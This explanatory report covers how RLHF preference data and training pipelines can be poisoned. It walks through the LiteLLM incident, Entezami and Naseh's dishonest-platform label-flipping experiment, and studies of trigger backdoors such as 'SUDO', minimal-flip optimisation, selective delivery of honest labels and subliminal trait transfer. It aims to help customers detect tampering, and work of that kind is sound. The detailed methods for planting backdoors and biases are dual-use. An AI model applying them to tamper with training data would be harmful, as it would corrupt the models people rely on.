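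A signature proves where a file came from, but a dishonest maintainer can sign malicious code, and an intruder inside the release process may be able to get it signed too. At LiteLLM, the altered scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing step, so a signing key kept there would have been as exposed as the passwords were. The company has since planned separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing, with credentials that expire quickly.

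A build is **reproducible** if anyone who builds the package from the public source code gets the same file, byte for byte. The customer or an outside group can then rebuild the package and compare hashes. This would have exposed both attacks of 2026, because the malicious files didn't correspond to anything in the public code. After its incident, LiteLLM made a similar comparison for 20 earlier releases and found that all matched.

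Exact matches are harder to get for the parts of training software compiled for a particular processor, since small differences in the compiler can change the resulting file. A match also shows only that the package was built from its source. If an attacker has put harmful code in the source itself, every rebuild will contain it, and the customer still depends on someone reading and understanding the code.

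### Isolating the training machine

By training on an isolated machine, a customer can also limit what malicious code can do once it is running. Such a machine has no internet connection and holds only the passwords the job requires. The LiteLLM malware couldn't have sent the data it collected anywhere from such a machine, and the Lightning malware couldn't have downloaded the program it relied on.

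Isolation is much weaker against an attack on the model, because the preference pairs, the training code and the weights all have to be on the machine. Malicious code can flip labels there without an outside connection, and the customer then takes the altered model off the machine. Isolation is still worth having if the customer controls the machine, because it stops an outsider from sending new instructions during the run or using stolen passwords to reach the original data. Hosted runs need other checks, which a later section covers.

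### Comparing two libraries

The remaining safeguard is to check the trained models instead of the code. The customer trains on the same data with two libraries from different developers, such as TRL and OpenRLHF, and compares the resulting models. If an attacker has altered only one library, the alteration will produce a difference between them.

But two honest runs will also differ, because libraries have different default settings, they may shuffle the data differently, and rounding errors build up over millions of calculations. So the customer can't just compare hashes of the weights and has to decide how much difference is too much.

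Suppose the customer trains one reward model with an unaltered library and another with a library that flips the preference in every pair about a certain company. The customer then tests both models on 1,000 preference pairs that it trusts, and the unaltered model agrees with 75% of them. Pairs about the company make up 1% of the data, or 10 of the test pairs. The unaltered model gets 7 or 8 of those right and the altered one gets 2 or 3, so the altered model's overall result is about half a percentage point lower. Chance alone can move a result on 1,000 pairs by more than one point, so the customer would see nothing unusual. With 200 test pairs about the company, the unaltered model would get about 150 right and the altered one about 50, but the customer would have to know which company to test.

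A better method is to score the same large set of answers with both reward models and read the pairs on which they disagree most. If many of these pairs concern one company or one political question, the customer can investigate that topic without having had to guess it in advance. This also works for DPO, using the rewards implied by each trained model. It will miss a backdoor unless the test prompts contain the trigger.

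The two runs also have to be independent. TRL and OpenRLHF share important components, including PyTorch, so an attacker who alters a shared component can bias both models in the same way. Python loaded the file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 at every start, so it would have run alongside either library. Using separate machines with separately installed software reduces this risk, but training then costs roughly twice as much. If the two models disagree, the customer needs a third run or a close reading of the code to find out which library is at fault.

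## The experiment with a dishonest RLHF platform

The malware of 2026 could have flipped labels, but nobody reported that it did. Entezami and Naseh had already tested in March 2025 how a customer's model would change if a platform flipped labels. In their scenario, a customer uses an RLHF platform to make a language model produce toxic text and hate speech less often, and the platform secretly works against that aim.

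### How the attack works

The platform runs the usual training with an extra stage at the start:

1. A classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, reads the customer's preference pairs and picks out those on the attacker's target topic.
2. The platform selects some or all of these pairs at random and swaps the chosen and rejected answers.
3. It puts the altered pairs back among the others and trains a reward model on the whole set.
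4. It trains the customer's language model against that reward model.

Steps 3 and 4 are the same as on an honest platform. The training code needs no changes, and the logs record a genuine run on the wrong data.

Entezami and Naseh built their classifier from DistilBERT, a small language model often used to classify text. They trained it on a public hate speech dataset to recognise attacks on people's gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age, and the platform targeted any pair that matched at least one of these categories. The classifier reached an accuracy of 93% and an F1 score of 0.83, a measure that falls when a classifier misses relevant texts or flags irrelevant ones. The platform would therefore miss some pairs involving hate speech and flip some unrelated ones.

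A match also doesn't show why people preferred one answer to the other. They may have rejected an answer because it was unhelpful or wrong, and flipping that pair trains the reward model to score unhelpful answers higher. A more careful attacker would flip a pair only if the rejected answer contained hate speech and the chosen one didn't.

Most of the platform's customers would notice nothing wrong, because the platform wouldn't change their data. Suppose a company wants a model that writes better database queries. The classifier finds no hate speech in the company's pairs, so the platform flips none of them and trains the same model an honest platform would have. The company could then recommend the platform to others in good faith.

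False alarms would do little harm to these customers. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of a company's pairs and the platform flipped them all, a preference supported by 90% of the honest labels would still have about 88% support. The platform could also leave a dataset unchanged unless the classifier found, say, at least 100 matches.

In a hosted service, the customer can't see the classifier. Hiding it in an open-source library would be harder, because DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters and the library would have to download a large file. A list of keywords would be less accurate but much easier to hide. Honest training software sometimes loads classifiers, for example to filter out toxic text, so finding one would be weak evidence of an attack. Entezami and Naseh studied how flipped labels affect the models, but didn't test whether someone reading the code would spot the attack.

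### What flipping does to the reward

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs on the target topic, and people marked the safe answer as better in 90 of them. The reward gap that fits these labels comes from running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of labels that favour the safe answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. When p is 0.9, the gap is 2.2.

If the platform flips a quarter of the pairs at random, it flips an average of 22.5 of the 90 that favoured the safe answer and 2.5 of the 10 that didn't. The safe answer then wins 90 − 22.5 + 2.5 = 70 pairs, and the gap falls to 0.85. If the platform flips half the pairs, the labels split 50–50 and the gap disappears, so the reward model learns no preference between safe and unsafe answers. Flipping three-quarters of the pairs makes the gap −0.85, and flipping every pair reverses the original gap to −2.2,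 as in the weather example.

After a quarter of the labels have changed, the reward model still favors the safe answer, but by a small enough margin that other qualities can outweigh it. Suppose it has learned from pairs on other topics to add 1.0 for a detailed answer, and the language model can reply to a prompt with either a short, safe answer or a detailed, hateful one. With honest labels, the safe answer leads by 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. After the attack, it trails by 1.0 − 0.85 = 0.15.

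Entezami and Naseh set β to 0.05, low enough for even this small deficit to matter. At the exact optimum, which real training doesn't reach, a lead of 1.2 would multiply the odds of the safe answer by about 26 billion, while a deficit of 0.15 would cut them to about a twentieth of their starting value.

These figures assume that the reward model treats all pairs on the topic alike and fits the labels perfectly. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, also treat flips as a change in the probability of each preference. They warn that this may not hold in practice, because real datasets are finite and often have only one label per pair.

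### The data and the models

Entezami and Naseh took the customer's data from HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. They selected 1,548 pairs in which their classifier had found hate speech and added 4,644 pairs chosen at random, so a quarter of the 6,192 pairs were on the target topic. They made four attacked versions of this dataset by flipping the preferences in 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the target pairs.

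They built the reward models from DistilBERT and the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They chose small models because the dataset was small. Each reward model was trained for ten passes through the data, although the results hardly improved after the first few.

They then used these reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2 language model, with 117 million, 345 million and 762 million parameters. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a model can change in one update. Two kinds of reward model, five versions of the dataset and three language models make 30 combinations.

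The language models trained on 30,328 prompts in a single pass. Of these, 27,328 came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Entezami and Naseh kept only those with a toxicity level above 0.4. The other 3,000 prompts came from everyday conversations. About 90% of the prompts therefore gave the models an opportunity to produce the kind of text that the flipped labels rewarded. A customer training a general assistant would use far fewer such prompts, so its model would have less opportunity to learn the behaviour.

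### Effects on the reward models

Entezami and Naseh first measured how often each reward model agreed with the human judgements in HH-RLHF's test set. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Target pairs flipped | Number of flipped pairs | Share of all pairs | Accuracy of DistilBERT | Accuracy of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 387 | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
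| 50% | 774 | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 1,161 | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 1,548 | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

With every target pair flipped, DistilBERT lost 6.7 percentage points and GPT-2 lost 3.3. GPT-2 declined unevenly, doing slightly better with half the target pairs flipped than with a quarter, and slightly better with all flipped than with three-quarters.

Part of the pattern fits the worked example. Accuracy measures only which answer has the higher score. Flipping fewer than half the pairs shrinks the gap between the two scores without reversing it, so accuracy should fall fairly little until the attacker flips more than half. GPT-2 lost about one point or less up to 50% and more than three points beyond it. DistilBERT also had its largest single drop between 50% and 75%, though it had already lost three points by 50%. Accuracy may therefore understate the effect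 of a partial attack. The smaller changes could easily be due to chance, which would typically move a score of 66% by about one point on 2,000 test pairs.

Even the honest reward models disagreed with people on a third of the test pairs. If the labels on the target topic favoured the safe answer by only 66% to 34%, the reward gap under honest labels would be 0.66, and flipping a quarter of the pairs would reduce it to 0.32. A reward model this weak only weakly trains the language model to avoid hate speech, even without the attack. It's therefore hard to tell how the same attack would affect a reward model that had learned the customer's preferences well.

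Entezami and Naseh also compared the scores that the honest and attacked reward models gave to 1,284 texts related to hate speech. Of these, 344 came from the HH-RLHF test set and 940 from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The attacked models generally gave higher scores, and the scores varied more with GPT-2 than with DistilBERT. They concluded that the attacked models were more likely to encourage hate speech.

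The higher average score is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the gaps between scores matter. Two honest reward models could give the same texts different average scores because their scales start at different points. ToxiGen also contains harmless statements about minorities, and Entezami and Naseh used all of its test samples, so a higher average doesn't show that the hateful texts gained most. A better test would have compared the score gap between hateful and harmless answers to the same prompt before and after the attack.

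### Effects on the language models

For the full test, Entezami and Naseh gave each trained language model prompts from the same set of 1,284 and scored its responses with the clean reward model, which was trained on the honest labels. Using one reward model for all the responses keeps the scores on the same scale.

The attacked language models' responses tended to score lower than those of the honestly trained models. The shift was usually largest when the platform had flipped all the target pairs, but Entezami and Naseh call it significant even when the platform had flipped only 25% of them, or 387 pairs out of 6,192 in total. The shifts were similar when the reward model was GPT-2 instead of DistilBERT.

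The largest language model didn't follow the pattern of the other two. After a full attack, its responses received scores close to zero, which Entezami and Naseh interpret as lower quality. They say the exact behaviour of an attacked model can't be fully predicted without a deeper analysis of the preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly notes that the effect of a single label on the trained model is hard to predict. An attacker might therefore get a model that is merely bad, which a customer is more likely to reject than a subtly biased one.

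The scoring method also favours the honestly trained models. They are scored by the clean reward model they were trained against, so they had learned to produce whatever it scores highly, including any quirks unrelated to hate speech. A language model trained against a different reward model would probably score somewhat lower even if that reward model were honest too. Entezami and Naseh would have needed a second honest reward model, trained from a different random starting point, and a language model trained against it to separate this effect from that of the attack.

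The scores are also an indirect measure of how much hate speech the model produces, which is what the customer cares about. A drop in score could mean more hate speech, but it could also mean dull or incoherent text. Entezami and Naseh didn't report the amount of hate speech, although they had a hate speech classifier that could have estimated it, and they didn't ask people to read the responses. They acknowledge that a reward model may not capture everything people prefer and that a large human evaluation would be more reliable.

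### Scale and repetition

All the models had fewer than one billion parameters. Entezami and Naseh attribute this to limited computing power and the size of their dataset, and they recommend testing larger models. A customer today would also normally start from a model that can already answer questions and has had some safety training, whereas GPT-2 only continues text. Safety training might make a model resist the flipped labels. But a larger reward model might learn the reversed preference more accurately, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models would be safer.

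Entezami and Naseh report a single accuracy for each reward model, without a margin of error, and don't mention repeating any run with a different random seed (the number that sets details such as the order of the training data). They also tried a second type of reward model, which was a useful check but doesn't show how much results would vary if only the seed changed. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably from run to run, so the odd result for the largest model might be due to chance. They also didn't search extensively for good training settings, so the honest models may not have been as good as they could have been.

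The target topic made up a quarter of the data by design, and Entezami and Naseh say the attack's success depends heavily on the dataset. If hate speech appeared in only 1% of the pairs in a dataset of the same size, the platform could still flip every label on the topic, but the reward model would have only about 62 flipped examples to learn from.

The experiment also covers only training with a separate reward model and PPO. Entezami and Naseh didn't test DPO, the method that Together AI, Google and OpenAI offer.

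The results are good evidence that flipping labels on one topic changes a small reward model, and that the change carries over to the language models trained against it. They are much weaker evidence that the attack would make a modern model hateful.

### Replications and larger tests

The full experiment has no known replication as of October 2026. Promptfoo's *RLHF Preference Data Poisoning*, an entry on the paper in a database of AI vulnerabilities, records no independent reproduction. Researchers who study poisoned preferences don't always cite the paper. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists seven experimental studies in this area but omits Entezami and Naseh's. Much of the later work on training services, including *Bait* (2026), treats the customer rather than the provider as the attacker.

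The lack of a replication matters because mistakes in RLHF code can produce convincing but misleading results. A paper published at a leading conference in 2025 argued that RLHF can unintentionally train models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the earlier paper's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and encouraged the models to exploit the reward. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Entezami and Naseh's work has no reported bugs of this kind, but nobody seems to have published a check of it.

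Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest larger test in *SAFER*. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, with between 0.5% and 5% of the labels flipped. To choose which labels to flip, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They found 32 features related to safety and flipped the pairs in which these features most clearly separated the chosen answer from the rejected one.

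The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unaltered labels scored 92.3 out of 100 on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, or about 510 pairs, reduced this score to 83.1, and flipping 5% reduced it to 71.8. The score for ordinary chat changed little, from 89.4 with no labels flipped to 91.3 with 5% flipped. In the larger model, flipping 5% reduced the safety score from 94.9 to 75.1, also without lowering the chat score.

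Flipping 5% of the labels at random had almost no effect on safety in either model. Similarly, in the worked example, random flips of 5% would leave 86% of the labels in favour of the safe answer. Entezami and Naseh chose at random among the pairs on their topic, so an attacker who selected the most influential pairs might need to flip fewer.

*SAFER* supports the first half of their finding, that a small number of flipped labels can damage one area and leave another intact. It used larger models, and its honest reward models were much better. But Shi and colleagues didn't train a language model against their reward models. Kusaka and colleagues trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters on flipped labels, although the attacker in their tests wanted longer answers instead of unsafe ones.

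## How much tampered feedback is enough

Other researchers have tested less tampering than Entezami and Naseh did, and larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Their answers range from a few hundred pairs to many thousands, partly because they measured different things. A reward model can change a lot while the language model trained against it hardly changes. The results also depend on what the attacker could alter, and few of these researchers had a dishonest provider in mind.

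### Changes in the reward model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who wants to plant a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. The annotator ends some prompts with a trigger word, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. To simulate this, they took the part of HH-RLHF in which people had judged harmlessness, added the trigger to some prompts and flipped their labels. They trained reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model.

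Altering 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, was enough to make the smaller reward model score the harmful answer higher more often than not on test prompts with the trigger. Its accuracy on those prompts fell from 73% to 42.5%, and to 28% when 5% of the pairs were altered. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing unusual.

An attacker can also add new pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack meant to make a model praise or criticise one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, without any trigger. An AI model rewrote good answers to mention the target, and the attacker added these as chosen answers. The added pairs amounted to 4.6% of a 44,000-pair dataset from HH-RLHF and 1% of a 349,000-pair dataset from Reddit.

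Baumgärtner and colleagues then compared each rewritten answer with the good answer it came from. A reward model trained on the clean HH-RLHF data scored the version with a favourable mention higher about 31% of the time, while the poisoned models did so 95% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 72%.

A feedback provider that only labels answers can't write new ones. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker with the same limit, who could read the whole dataset before choosing which labels to flip. The attacker's goal was to produce longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by length. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public collection of 330,000 pairs, choosing pairs where a flip would strongly favour longer answers with little effect on safety. The reward model then scored the longer answer higher in 50% of test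 pairs, up from 42%. Its accuracy at picking the safer answer fell by only one percentage point, to 69%.

Kusaka and colleagues give a mathematical explanation of why well-chosen flips go further. They describe a reward model as a set of numerical features of an answer, with a weight for each feature. For pair i, write dᵢ for the difference between the two answers' features and pᵢ for the probability that the label favours the first answer. If the features are fixed, the weights that training arrives at depend on the labels only through this sum over all pairs:

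Σ pᵢ dᵢ

Two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model. The sum has one component for each feature of the reward model, and a dataset usually has far more pairs than features. So an attacker can usually reach the same reward model with many different sets of flips, and can look for the smallest. Kusaka and colleagues show that this search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. The search can also reduce the number of flips in somebody else's attack without changing its effect.

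Suppose length is the reward model's only feature. Flipping one pair whose answers differ by 200 words changes the sum as much as flipping ten pairs whose answers differ by 20 words. If the reward model also has a feature for safety, an attacker who doesn't want to affect safety has to keep the safety component of the sum unchanged, which rules out some of the most effective flips. Kusaka and colleagues prove more generally that giving the reward model a richer set of fixed features never reduces the number of flips the attack needs, and may increase it. If training also changes the features, several reward models may fit the labels equally well, and the attacker can't be sure which one the customer will get.

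### What reaches the language model

Rando and Tramèr reversed the reward model's preferences by altering 212 pairs, but they needed to alter about ten times as many to plant the backdoor in the language model. The trigger began to produce harmful answers when they had altered about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 pairs, and worked better at 10%.

The main reason is that the language model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning. An attacker who controls only the feedback can't insert harmful answers for the reward model to score, and if the language model rarely writes them, the reward model has few to reward. The attack also relied on reinforcement learning reusing the altered prompts.

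Some conditions lowered the threshold. Altering 3% of the pairs was enough if the reinforcement learning ran for two passes, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker targeted only prompts about murder, but the backdoor then had little effect on prompts about other subjects. Rando and Tramèr tested the finished models on 224 prompts and used a clean reward model to judge the answers, so the thresholds are approximate.

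They considered 5% probably impractical for an annotator, but a provider that handles the whole dataset could reach it easily.

Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded by tampering with as little as 1% of the preference pairs, but their attacker also put the rewritten answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the language model sometimes mentioned the target before reinforcement learning began. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model generated 32 answers to every prompt and then trained on the highest-scoring one.

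Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded, meaning that the intended mentions became more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of answers after three rounds. Favourable mentions appeared for at least 95% of test prompts in all six attacks on HH-RLHF and in four of the six on the Reddit data. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and five of those attacks ended with them in 3% of answers or fewer.

Every attack succeeded when the model already made the intended kind of mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning. An attacker who can influence only the reward model would therefore probably need a subject that the language model already brings up. The 5.3% figure comes from one language model with 11 billion parameters, so it may not apply to other models. Customers would easily notice the most successful attacks, since almost every answer mentioned Coca-Cola. Baumgärtner and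 colleagues suggest that a real attacker would want the mentions only in answers to certain prompts, but they didn't test this.

Wang and colleagues' flips had a subtler effect. The attacked language model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments). Flipping the same number of labels with less careful selection produced longer answers on only 57% of prompts. The carefully chosen flips raised the share of harmful answers from 7% to 10%, while the less carefully chosen ones raised it to 14%. Flips chosen to encourage exclamation marks instead raised the share of answers containing them from 2% to 76%.

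A model trained with DPO can also learn a preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) reported DPO runs in which 10% of the pairs taught models to be negative about AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to give the attacker's chosen answers a higher probability than the rejected ones, but they expressed the attitude less reliably when they wrote their own answers to new prompts.

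*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison of DPO models, covering 22 of them. The researchers altered 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs by adding a trigger question, "What do you think?", to the prompt and one of four names, such as Tesla or Trump, to the chosen answer. When the prompt contained the trigger, the average increase in how often a model used the names ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across models.

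They also flipped labels for particular qualities in 5% of another dataset, again with the trigger. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty scores fell by less than 12. An attacker may find some qualities much easier to damage than others.

Fu and colleagues varied the share of altered pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama 3 8B and the name Tesla, their fitted formula is:

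ln(frequency) = 143.37 × share − 7.41

The formula predicts that Tesla appears in about 0.25% of answers with 1% of the data altered, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%, so each extra percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of poisoned data can change a model dramatically, but their formula only weakly supports this for Llama 3 8B, because most of the increase comes after 3%.

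The choice of trigger can matter more than the amount of data. With the same 3% of the data altered, the increase for Tesla in Llama 3 8B was 6 percentage points when the trigger was "What do you think?" and 94 when it was "energy saving mode". A model that resists one trigger may therefore be vulnerable to another. The unwanted behaviour can also appear with triggers that were not in the attacker's examples. When Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers, it also appeared with 2026 and 2027.

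### Comparing the attackers' powers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) compared two levels of access on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal, called a wag, as real. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. Most of the experiments used KTO, a method similar to DPO that trains on single upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs of responses.

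With direct access to the data, the attacker could write both the question and the false answer. The trained model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers.

An ordinary user can't write the model's answers, so in Hillel and colleagues' experiment the user asked the model to pick at random between a true and a false statement, then upvoted the false one. This raised the rate of false multiple-choice answers from 5% to as much as 65%, but open-ended answers showed no such change with this amount of feedback. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of open-ended answers were false. Multiple-choice tests can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker has achieved.

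The user had more success with insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest it's easier to strengthen something a model can already do than to contradict what it has learned. This fits Baumgärtner and colleagues' finding that attacks worked best when the model already mentioned the target. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, the false claim appeared in only 5% of open-ended answers.

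The table compares these attackers with a dishonest provider. The last column is a judgement based on the access each type of provider normally has.

| Study | What the attacker could change | Amount of tampering | Effect on the language model | Power compared with a provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels in one annotator's share of the data | About 5%, or 2,100 pairs | Trigger unlocks harmful answers | Less: a provider controls every label |
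| Baumgärtner and colleagues | New pairs, which also enter supervised fine-tuning | 1% (3,500 pairs) or 4.6% (2,000 pairs) | 18 of 24 attacks succeed | Similar to a feedback provider that also writes answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Any label in the dataset | 5% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts | Similar to a feedback provider that only labels |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts, answers and labels in part of the data | 3% for names, 5% for qualities | Names appear 0.7 to 82 points more often with the trigger | More than a feedback provider that only labels; less than an operator |
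| Hillel and colleagues, ordinary user | The user's own prompts and votes | 10%, or 200 examples | Little effect on open-ended claims; insecure code in 60% of answers | Much less |
| Hillel and colleagues, direct access | Prompts, answers and votes in part of the data | 10%, or 200 examples | False claim in 93% of open-ended answers | Similar to a feedback provider that also writes prompts and answers |
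| Kusaka and colleagues | Any label in the dataset | A calculated minimum that depends on the data | Same target model with fewer flips | Similar to a feedback provider that only labels |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Part of the training data | 10% | Partial spread of a negative attitude to AI | Less than an operator |

A platform operator can change the training program or the model's weights, which no attacker in these experiments could do. An operator may therefore need less tampered feedback than the table lists.

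A trigger is also less useful to some providers than to others. It helps an attacker who can send prompts to the finished model or predict what its users will type. A company that wants more favourable mentions of its products would benefit more from an effect that needs no trigger.

### Model size and dataset size

Larger models don't consistently resist tampering better. Rando and Tramèr's language models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters both became vulnerable at about 5%. In Fu and colleagues' test with inserted names, the pattern differed between model families:

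- Qwen 2.5 became more vulnerable overall, from 8 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, before falling to 54 at 32 billion.
- Llama 2 went the other way, from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion.
- Yi 1.5 barely responded at either 6 billion or 9 billion.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of attack on fine-tuning and also found no steady relationship with model size. One backdoor that earlier work had reported as almost perfect in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. These tests weren't specifically about preference data. The results above also stop at 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that leading companies train.

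Larger datasets may not offer much protection either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor across these sizes, even though the largest model trained on more than 40 times as much text as the smallest.

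That result was for a simple trigger introduced during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments, but it doesn't follow that 250 preference pairs would be enough to steer a customer's model. Rando and Tramèr's 212 pairs changed the reward model but didn't produce a working backdoor in the language model.

For preference data, the evidence is mixed on whether the number of altered examples matters more than their share. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 examples of false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, so about 1% of the data was poisoned. The model chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without any poisoned examples. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters most.

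Rando and Tramèr lean towards the view that the share of altered data matters, rather than the number of altered examples. Two passes over data with 3% altered gave a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5% altered, although the model was trained on more altered prompts in total. But a model may learn less from repeated examples than from new ones, so this comparison doesn't settle the question. If the number is what matters, a provider could hide a few hundred altered pairs among a million unaltered ones, and a customer who checked a random sample of 1,000 would probably find none.

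### Selecting among honest judgements

Some of the pairs that Baumgärtner and colleagues added come close to steering a model without any false judgements. Most of these set a good answer, rewritten to mention the target, against an answer that people had rejected. Reward models trained on clean data already scored the rewritten answer higher in 80% of such pairs from Reddit and 58% of those from HH-RLHF. Many honest readers would probably have agreed with those labels. But the attacker still had to invent the answers, and some of the other added pairs had more doubtful labels.

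A provider can steer a model by selecting which genuine judgements to deliver, without inventing any. Suppose it collects judgements on 1,000 pairs in which one answer recommends a certain product. The product suits the question in half of the pairs, so honest annotators choose the recommendation 500 times and the other answer 500 times. A reward model trained on all 1,000 pairs learns no general preference for the product.

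Now suppose the provider delivers all 500 pairs that favour the product and only 56 of the others. The product wins 90% of the delivered pairs, which gives a reward gap of 2.2, the same as in the weather example. If the customer has ordered 1,000 pairs, the provider can collect 1,800, then deliver 900 that favour the product and 100 that don't. Every label is an honest judgement, so the customer would find nothing wrong by having other people judge the same pairs.

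This costs the provider money, because it pays for 800 judgements that it never delivers. Flipping 400 of the original 1,000 labels would produce the same proportions without collecting more labels. In Kusaka and colleagues' sum, leaving out a pair removes its contribution, while flipping it also adds an opposite one. For a small shift in an evenly divided dataset, leaving out a pair has about half the effect of flipping one.

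Selection also can't easily create a preference that annotators rarely express. If they had chosen the product in only 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the provider would have to discard 889 of the other 900 to reach 90%. The provider would then have to pay for many more judgements, or the customer would be more likely to notice the shortage of pairs. The method therefore suits subjects on which honest opinion is divided, such as competing products or political questions.

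Discarding judgements isn't suspicious in itself, since feedback providers normally remove careless or inconsistent work. A platform operator could do the same by skipping some of the pairs in a customer's uploaded file during training. The reward gap in this example is calculated under the Bradley–Terry model, so it shows what a reward model would learn from the selected pairs, not how much of the preference a language model would learn.

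### Hidden traits in AI-written answers

Some providers use an AI model to write the answers as well as judge them. The text may then carry a trait that readers can't see. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, although the training data never mentioned them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment.

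Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and showed it in Qwen2.5 7B. Other researchers found it in Gemma 3 4B. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and the student had to share a base model. A hosted training service would easily meet this condition because it knows which base model the customer picked, but a feedback provider might have to guess.

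The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter instead of the whole model. If that is right, customers who train all the weights would be at less risk, but many hosted training jobs train only an adapter.

These experiments used supervised training on the teacher's text, without preference pairs, so they don't show that a provider could pass on a hidden trait through RLHF. If the same teacher wrote both answers in a pair, much of the trait might cancel out, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. A provider could avoid this by having the teacher write only the chosen answers. Customers also sometimes do supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers before preference training, as Rando and Tramèr did, and as Baumgärtner and colleagues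 did. That step is much closer to Cloud and colleagues' experiment, and it has no rejected answer to cancel the trait.

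## What the customer can and cannot verify about the preference data

A customer who worries about tampered feedback may ask whether the preference data is sound. This is really three questions, and the answer to one is often no help with the others:

- Integrity: is this the data I sent?
- Origin: who or what made these judgements?
- Honesty: do the labels report what the raters preferred?

The checks available to the customer depend on who made the data.

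| | The customer made the data | A feedback provider made the data |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A hash reveals any change since the customer finished the file | A hash reveals any change since delivery, but not before it |
| Origin | The customer knows its raters and can watch them work | The customer relies on the provider's records and on statistical clues |
| Honesty | The customer can question its raters, repeat items and compare one person's work with another's | The customer can relabel a sample and add control questions, but can rarely prove that a particular label is false |

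### Whether the file has changed

When the customer made the data, integrity is the easiest of the three to check, because the hash of an altered copy won't match the hash of the customer's file. A matching hash doesn't show which file the operator trained on, so the customer also needs proof about the training run (discussed in a later section).

A hash is less useful when a feedback provider made the data. If the provider publishes a hash on delivery, the customer can tell whether anybody changed the file afterwards. But if the provider flipped labels before computing the hash, the file will still match it.

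The provider could publish a hash of each judgement as soon as a rater submits it. This would stop the provider from quietly revising judgements later, but not from entering false ones itself.

Jin and colleagues assume in their auditing scheme that the customer supplies the training data. The scheme checks that nobody has altered the stored records and that the operator did the calculations correctly. If a supplier sold the customer false labels, the operator could train on them faithfully and pass every audit.

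### Who or what made the judgements

A customer that buys judgements normally sees only the finished labels, whereas one that employs its own raters knows who they are and can record how they work. Even if the provider promised human experts, the labels could come from a chatbot or from people the provider never vetted.

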